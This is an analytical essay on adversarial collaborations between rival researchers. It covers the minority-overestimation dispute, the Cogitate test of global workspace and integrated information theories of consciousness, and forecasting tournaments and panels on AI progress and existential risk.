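In 2022 Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported that people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority, even more so when the group is also a minority in their own society. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected that the experiment had shown Black and White faces on a white background, where dark faces stand out more. When they repeated it on white and black backgrounds, the pattern depended on the background, as it did with dark and light gray discs, which carry no social information.

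The two camps then took part in the collaboration that Mellers and colleagues published in June 2026. The team used large language models to extract and organize the competing claims, to help identify the central disagreements, and to help generate initial designs for experiments. The human collaborators refined these designs into two preregistered experiments, varying the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Varying the communities helps answer the objection about brightness, because a dark face on a white background is equally conspicuous wherever the viewer lives.

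People again overestimated the size of the minority, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their community, as Kardosh and colleagues had claimed. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one run without AI, so the project doesn't show whether the models made the work faster or fairer. They suggest, however, that an AI tool could make a collaboration seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. The agreement also covers only one dispute. In February 2026, Kardosh and Sklar were still arguing, in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, with a different group of researchers, who think people overestimate small groups because they fall back on prior expectations when unsure.

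*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system that automates much more of the process. AI agents represent rival theories, and the system searches for models and experiments that would distinguish between the theories. The researchers tested it in a simulation on three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. AI agents have no reputations to protect, which removes one obstacle to conceding, but an agent's concession doesn't mean that the psychologists who hold the losing theory agree.

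### Collaborations that never start or fall apart

Most disputes never lead to an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* identified 17 that had produced a publication or were close to it, the earliest from 1988, though its literature search probably missed some. It also found one that had collapsed, after which the collaborators published separate papers. Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that his work with Klein took years and nearly collapsed more than once.

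Researchers have good reasons to avoid adversarial collaboration. It takes longer than an ordinary study and often ends in a modest conclusion, while journals and universities reward novelty. Junior researchers may also find it intimidating. One survey participant was anxious because the opponent who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". Researchers who suspect their theory would fail a fair test have the most reason to refuse, so this method may be hardest to use on the theories that most need testing.

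Arbiters can keep some troubled projects going. They have reported pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads. One arbiter kept the experimental condition labels hidden from herself until she had analyzed the data and written up the results.

Participants most often advised choosing opponents carefully, and they recommended people who are open, calm and friendly. This advice makes a project more likely to finish, but leaves out the most stubborn defenders of each view. Two moderates may then reach an agreement that their own camps ignore. The survey's organizers suggest that if a theory's main defenders refuse to take part, their less prominent collaborators could stand in for them. That would get the experiment done, but the main defenders could still say it hadn't tested their version of the theory.

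### How often people change their minds

The survey is the best available evidence on changes of mind, but it probably makes the method look too good. The organizers contacted 87 people and 29 replied, none of them from a project that had failed. Ten of the 29 (34%) reported that beliefs had shifted. They were asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so some may have meant mainly their opponents.

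No participant reported that the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider". The organizers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

These answers may reflect stubbornness, but the results may also have been too mixed to justify a bigger change. One arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought no result so far had justified it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to record each side's confidence before and after the test and work out how much the evidence should have changed it.

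Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher. It argues that these projects do not overcome human bias and often end with a call for more research, and that AI could help by declaring a winner. An impartial judge would be useful when one side refuses to accept a clear result. But in the study of political rigidity, the judge would still have had to decide whether a difference of two or three points matters, which the rivals had left open.

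A collaboration can be useful even if nobody changes sides. The rivals may narrow their claims, as Killingsworth and Kahneman did about income. They may also produce data that both sides accept. Bowes and colleagues have made theirs public, so anyone who dislikes their interpretation can apply their own cutoff. A written record of predictions also makes it harder for either side to say later that it expected the result. Even when no experiment is possible, as with forecasts about AI, people can check such a record against what happens.

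## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

The rival psychologists mostly argued about single claims, such as whether happiness levels off with income. Neuroscientists have since tried adversarial collaboration on whole theories of consciousness. Their dispute is closer to the one about AI risk, because someone who holds a broad theory can explain away almost any single result.

Itay Yaron, a doctoral student in Tel Aviv, surveyed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness and found that a study's design largely predicted which theory it would support, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

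### The two theories

Global neuronal workspace theory is mainly the work of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. On this theory, the brain handles most information unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a "workspace" broadcasts it to many other brain areas. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition and requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

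The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory by starting from features he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and asking what kind of physical system could have them. His answer is a network that influences itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not. The theory's supporters think this network lies mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain.

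### Designing a test that both sides accepted

In March 2018 a representative of the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Christof Koch, a supporter of Tononi's theory, hosted a workshop in Seattle for 14 people. Dehaene and Tononi came, along with Hakwan Lau, who defends a third family of theories. The group found no predictions that would separate Lau's approach from Dehaene's, so they left his approach for another project. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither of the remaining theories, led what became the Cogitate Consortium.

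Kahneman advised the three leaders, whose plan resembled his own protocol. He warned them that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result is inconvenient, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it.

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, with Dehaene, Tononi and Koch among the co-authors. The consortium also registered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and what each outcome would mean.

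Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results of the first experiment in *Nature*. They tested 256 people with three methods, using two or three laboratories for each:

- 120 people had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow.
- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields.
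- 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, such as one face and one clock. In a block of trials with those targets, the letters and symbols didn't matter to the task, but participants still saw them. This let the researchers separate the brain activity involved in seeing something from the activity involved in reporting it, which earlier studies had mixed together.

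The consortium kept the theories' supporters away from data collection and analysis, with one apparent exception. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's history of the project, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, which recorded from implanted electrodes. Other people collected the data there, and researchers elsewhere ran the main analyses, so her dual role probably made little difference.

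The researchers used a third of the MRI and MEG data to refine their methods, then ran the final tests on the rest. They didn't split the data from implanted electrodes this way, because patients with such electrodes are rare. This is a weakness, since several of the most important results come from those patients.

### What passed and what failed

Each camp made three main predictions. The first was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. The researchers tested it by training software to identify from brain activity what kind of picture someone was looking at, or which way it faced. The second was about how the brain maintains an experience while a picture stays on the screen, and the third was about which brain areas synchronize their activity.

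| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information? | **Passed.** The back of the brain held information about both category and orientation, and adding prefrontal data didn't improve accuracy. The consortium had marked this prediction as non-critical for the theory. | **Mixed.** The prefrontal cortex held information about category. Only MEG picked up orientation there, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. |
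| How does an experience last? | **Passed.** Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, but information about orientation faded. | **Failed.** The prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but not, as predicted, when it disappeared. |
| Which areas synchronize? | **Failed.** Synchrony within the back of the brain was brief, and the theory requires it to last. | **Failed** on the registered measure. A different measure, which the researchers tried afterwards, gave the predicted result. |

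The failure in the middle row is the hardest to dismiss. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses at both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

Some of the passes were narrow. For predictions about how an experience lasts, the consortium chose a lenient rule that let a theory pass if the predicted pattern held for any one feature of the picture. Integrated information theory passed this test even though only eight of 53 face-selective electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active as predicted.

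### How each side read the results

The consortium announced the results in New York in June 2023. Of the two theories, integrated information theory had more successes. Boly told the audience that the results supported the theory's claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. She later suggested that the missing synchrony "may be due to sampling limitations".

Dehaene joked that he would follow Kahneman's advice, and said he was happy that the prefrontal cortex had responded even to pictures that didn't matter to the task. He suspected that the expected response at the end of a picture was missing because people's minds had wandered, so their experience no longer followed what was on the screen. He also thought the other theory had faced an easier challenge, because nobody had tested its mathematical core.

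He had a point about the hurdles, since integrated information theory had two critical predictions at stake and his own theory had three. Integrated information theory passed one, and his theory passed none cleanly. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023) concluded that if integrated information theory did not win, its rival "certainly did worse". That is a fair summary of the scores, but a theory with fewer predictions at stake also has fewer ways to fail.

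Koch did concede a bet that evening, which, unlike either theory, had a deadline. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain activity that underlies consciousness within 25 years, and he admitted that they hadn't.

### The "pseudoscience" letter

Lau was one of the study's reviewers for *Nature*. In July 2023 he advised that it was hard to argue that the project meaningfully tested the theories, partly because the researchers had not specified carefully enough where in the brain they would look. He then helped write an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, according to The New York Times (2025). Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported that the letter appeared in September 2023 with 124 signatures.

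The signers argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. Lau had a stake in the result, though this doesn't make his objections wrong. Ferrante and colleagues note that the weak prefrontal findings also challenge some theories of the kind he defends, and cite a paper he co-wrote as an example.

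Other researchers, including some critics of the theory, called the letter "so bad" and poorly reasoned, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023). They feared that such accusations would damage the whole field. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* noted that the letter was only a few paragraphs long and had about ten times as many signers as citations.

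The signers made a fuller case in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new article was an attempt at damage control.

The critics' argument is partly right, but it applies to both theories. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about the brain that supporters had attached to each core. If the link between core and brain is loose, neither the failed synchrony prediction nor the successful predictions are strong evidence about integrated information theory, and Boly can't claim the successes as support.

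### Did anyone give up a theory?

Neither Dehaene nor Tononi did. When the study appeared in *Nature*, Lau told The New York Times that he didn't get the impression the results had "done anything to the theories". *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

Mudrik et al. (2025), an exchange among proponents of five theories, say the field has not converged and is significantly polarized. They also report an intense debate over whether the theories are about the same phenomenon. Olivia Carter, a psychologist, raised this doubt in 2023, saying that one of the two tested theories was about the content of experience and the other was more about working memory and attention. If she is right, part of the dispute is about what the word "consciousness" means, and brain scans cannot settle that part.

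The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more positive. He thought the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds", meaning people outside the two camps. That is a reasonable goal, but the consortium didn't measure whether outsiders changed their minds.

### Why a failed prediction need not sink a theory

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. To get from "consciousness is a global broadcast" to "these electrodes will record a burst when the picture disappears", researchers have to add assumptions. Here they assumed that the workspace depends on the prefrontal cortex, that people notice the picture disappearing, and that the electrodes can pick up the burst. When no burst appears, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which, so a supporter can keep the theory and give up an assumption.

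This is not always an excuse. How much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory depends on how sure people were of the auxiliary assumptions beforehand. Suppose an observer gives a theory a 60% chance of being true. If the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are both true, the predicted result is certain. If either or both are false, the prediction has the same chance of failing in each case. Then the prediction fails.

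| Confidence in the assumptions before the test | Confidence in the theory after the failure |
|---|---|
| 30% | 51% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 95% | 7% |

The calculation treats the theory and the assumptions as independent. The failure counts heavily against the theory if the assumptions are solid, but the observer can reasonably discount it if they are shaky. So it is best to argue about the assumptions before the test, when nobody knows which side they will help.

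The consortium tried to ensure that a missing brain response could not be blamed on a weak signal. It showed people large, clear pictures and used three recording methods to compensate for one another's weaknesses. These precautions worked fairly well in testing the workspace theory. The prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the pictures appeared, so poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain why the recordings showed no response there when the pictures disappeared.

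The joint test worked less well against integrated information theory. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory's supporters expected lasting synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Boly's complaint about sampling therefore has some basis, although MEG recordings didn't show lasting synchrony either.

Dehaene's explanation about wandering minds shows how a document that both sides have approved can still leave room to explain away a failed prediction. In one passage, Melloni and colleagues assume that people will experience each picture for as long as it is on the screen. In another, they expect a burst at the end only if the person consciously detects the ending, and in a third they say that it will "possibly" occur. A surprise memory test confirmed that people had seen the pictures, but not that they had noticed each one disappear.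 Dehaene's explanation would have been much easier to check if the consortium had asked some participants whether they noticed the pictures disappearing.

### Marking predictions before the data arrive

The consortium's most useful precaution was to decide in advance which predictions were critical to each theory. Melloni and colleagues call the location of consciousness in the brain the most testable disagreement between the two camps, but they list it as only an "auxiliary" prediction of integrated information theory. The theory's success in the first row of the results is therefore not very impressive, because many other theories make the same prediction and a failure would have counted little against this one.

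Labels alone were not enough, because the consortium had no formal method for adding up successes and failures of different importance. Ferrante and colleagues call for one and decline to give a verdict on either theory. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes how a later collaboration, Intrepid, plans to combine the registered predictions of its rival theories in a single statistical comparison. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe new tests of Dehaene's and Tononi's theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

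People who disagree about AI risk will need the same kind of labels, whether they are arguing about tests of AI agents or about politics. Suppose a risk skeptic believes that societies respond to danger, and so predicts that governments will pass strict safety rules within two years of the first serious AI accident. If the accident happens and no rules follow, he can say that the accident was too small, that an election got in the way, or that the companies fixed the problem themselves, and any of these might be true. If the rules do pass, an opponent who worries about AI risk and predicted that competition between companies would defeat them can say that they are too weak to count.

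Before any accident happens, the two could agree on how many deaths or dollars in damage would make it serious, and on what counts as a strict rule. Each could also write down how far a failed prediction would move their estimate of catastrophe. A prediction whose failure would move the skeptic from 1% to 5% is central to his view, while one that would move him only to 1.1% is peripheral, and his opponent should look for a better test. The skeptic may find that all his testable predictions are peripheral. That would be disappointing, but he could learn it in an afternoon, whereas the consortium spent seven years on its first experiment.

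## Forecasters and AI experts in a tournament and a repeated panel

In a forecasting tournament, people write down their predictions and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In 2025 it began surveying a larger panel of AI experts every month. The outcomes known so far show that both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but they don't settle who is right about 2100.

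### How the tournament worked

The participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next they worked in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's forecasts and arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. The organizers paid participants for accuracy and for written reasons that persuaded others, which gave them a motive to share their best arguments.

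Rewarding honest forecasts is easy when the answer will arrive soon. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect the lowest score when they report what they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, if she says 30%, and 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25, if she says 10%.

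This approach fails for forecasts about 2100. Few people will work hard for a prize 78 years away. Anyone who correctly predicted human extinction could never collect the prize, so a forecaster who cared only about the money would put the chance of extinction at zero.

### Guessing the other group's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize is larger the closer the prediction is to that median, so the organizers can pay out within days. Someone who expects the other team to be careful and well informed has a good reason to work out the true answer, because the other team's median should match it.

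The method could also reward laziness. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. All three could win by saying zero, but if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the modeling, they have to do it too in order to win. This works only if they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

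Another weakness is that forecasters may ignore information that only they have. Someone who has read an obscure article in a foreign language gains nothing by using it if the other team has never seen it. Karger and his co-authors recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

In a randomized experiment on questions with checkable answers, Karger and colleagues found that people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that didn't expect to be held accountable for accuracy. The result is encouraging, but it comes from questions where careful people could be expected to converge.

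The tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions with dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately guessed the medians of the experts and the superforecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. That caution is justified for AI because the two groups did not converge. An expert could keep her own high forecast, correctly guess that the superforecasters' median was low, and score well whether or not that median was correct.

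### The forecasts for 2100

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
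| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' figures in the first two rows come from the AI specialists among them. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than AI in particular.

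Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they didn't risk an embarrassing score. They also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

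The first finding is ambiguous, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second looks like the false consensus effect and is harder to explain away, since the worried participants had months to read what the others thought.

Participants who were good at guessing other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of every risk. This does not show that the lower estimates are better, because the superforecasters beat the experts at this task only by being better at guessing what other superforecasters thought. The two groups were about equally good at guessing the experts' views. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often worked together, so their advantage may have come from knowing one another well.

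The groups came closer to agreeing about what to do. The organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded. When the organizers asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second. Even with imaginary money, agreeing to give AI the largest share goes further than agreeing that AI poses serious risks, because giving more to AI left less for other risks.

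### Complaints about the experts and the discussion

Only 32 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-term risks in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. The organizers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they acknowledged that the volunteers were not representative of their fields. The experts' 3% is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

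Many of the experts also dropped out. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison that quotes two versions of the organizers' paper, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages, so 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left early. The organizers kept these people's forecasts in the relevant analyses, so dropout didn't remove their views from the results, as it can in a Delphi panel. But it did weaken the discussion, because many of the experts who were supposed to persuade the superforecasters had left, and by the end superforecasters outnumbered experts by almost two to one.

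Participants who stayed described declining effort. In comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. One superforecaster thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over dozens of questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. Some teammates gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

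Each side also thought the other's understanding was shallow. A participant worried about AI could not get skeptical superforecasters to look closely at recent progress, while a more skeptical one thought most of the worried camp knew machine learning only superficially.

The organizers later wrote that not keeping participants anonymous after the first stage "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private (2025 paper, quoted in *Deep Analysis*). But better conditions might not have helped much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that views also converged very little in a follow-up in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question.

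The forecasts may be less precise than they look. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so the format may not be the only cause. An institute employee guessed that tournament participants were less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. Even a hundredth of that shift would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

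### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. The superforecasters were nearly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

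Both groups had underestimated AI. The next table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
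| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The experts did better on all four questions, but that is too few to show that they understand AI better, especially since rapid progress in language models contributed to every result.

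The experts' optimism about technology served them less well on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The two groups' similar overall accuracy may therefore hide opposite strengths, since the superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI.

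Most individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. So skeptics can't dismiss the concerned side as bad forecasters, and the skeptics' own mistakes about benchmarks don't show that they are wrong about extinction. A stronger relationship may appear when more questions come due in 2030, though 38 questions on such different subjects should probably have revealed a very strong one already.

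### A panel that answers every month

A tournament records opinions over a few months, and participants in the 2022 tournament made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To track opinions over a longer period, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer the same monthly surveys.

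For many questions, panelists give a median forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. For the share of American work hours that would involve generative AI in 2030, the median expert's central forecast was 18% and the 25th-percentile forecast was 9%. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

Because the experts give ranges, the researchers can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's forecast of a test score centers on 20% and another's on 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging the two forecasts into one distribution gives a variance of 200. Half comes from the experts' own uncertainty (10 squared), and half from the distance between each central estimate and the midpoint of 30% (also 10 squared). If discussion moved both central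 estimates to 30% without changing the standard deviations, the variance would fall to 100.

The real figures were almost the same as in this example. Across the questions that allowed ranges, 51% of the variation was between experts and 49% was within individual experts' forecasts. Even if the experts agreed completely on their central estimates, a very wide range of possible futures would therefore remain. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so an organizer who picks one expert from each profession would not necessarily get the full range of views.

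Some questions have no obvious objective answer, so the researchers let the panel decide. They asked panelists to predict whether the average panelist in 2030 would say AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario, in which progress levels off near where it was in 2025, and 23% to the rapid one. This is close to reciprocal scoring, except that the panelists will have five more years of evidence before they answer.

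### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its eighth survey between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the first about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answer on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% gave an answer more than one level higher and 11% gave one more than one level lower.

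The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. They did so without a debate, over nine months in which AI improved quickly, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had hardly moved them on risk. The comparison is loose because the questions are different, but it suggests that events can persuade people who aren't persuaded by their opponents' arguments.

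Several of the panel's forecasts now look much too slow:

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
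| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the hours a human expert needs | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

The FrontierMath result is from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had been more bullish than most, but had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026. Among the panel's experts, 23% had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

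The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the test had 15 problems. The winning model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. Still, the median expert had expected models to take five years to reach that score.

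Todd's review found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off about AI, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Murphy and colleagues stressed in 2025 that most of the panel expected far slower progress than those leaders did. So far, the leaders have been closer to the truth on benchmarks. Benchmark results don't settle the leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, or the panel's forecasts about work, electricity and companionship in 2030. They count against skeptics who expected weak models, but they don't yet test the view that powerful models will change society slowly.

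### What scores can settle about 2100

Scoring forecasts of how quickly AI will advance can improve them. It can also reveal a bias shared by a whole group, as it did when both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the same benchmarks. Scoring these forecasts helps with the dispute about risk when people have said in advance how their estimates of risk depend on the speed of progress. In the institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast of catastrophe was 2% with slow progress and 10% with fast progress. By 2030, observers should know which of those forecasts applies, but not whether 10% was the right number.

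People can also respond to a missed forecast by trusting the benchmark less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because the tests measure little of what matters. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued for such long timelines, disagrees with people who expect human-level AI sooner partly for this reason, so a surprising score on FrontierMath should change his views less than theirs.

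Unless disaster happens, even waiting until 2100 would provide little evidence about which group was right, because both gave disaster a low probability. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the observer should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only 50.7%, because they had given survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. If there has been no AI catastrophe either, that figure rises only to 52.7%, because the experts had put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%.

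The arrival of AGI might not change a skeptic's forecast much. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. But the new question didn't specify a cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, so the assumption may have made little difference. The superforecasters had also given only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, they will have been badly wrong about AI, but many of them could still consistently think that extinction is very unlikely.

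## Skeptics and concerned experts search for cruxes: the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After the 2022 tournament, its organizers wanted fewer participants to spend more time each. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 risk skeptics and 11 concerned participants work on one ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They asked both groups to look for cruxes, especially events before 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100.

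The researchers considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might disagree about what will happen by 2030, or only about what will happen after that. Or they might differ about something much wider than AI, such as which kinds of evidence to trust.

### Eleven people on each side

The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all came from the tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people likely to say more than 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. However, in their first forecasts, two of the skeptics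 gave more than 1%, and three of the concerned participants gave 10% or less.

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The organizers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over eight weeks the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. As extra preparation, the skeptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no similar preparation on skeptical arguments for the concerned group.

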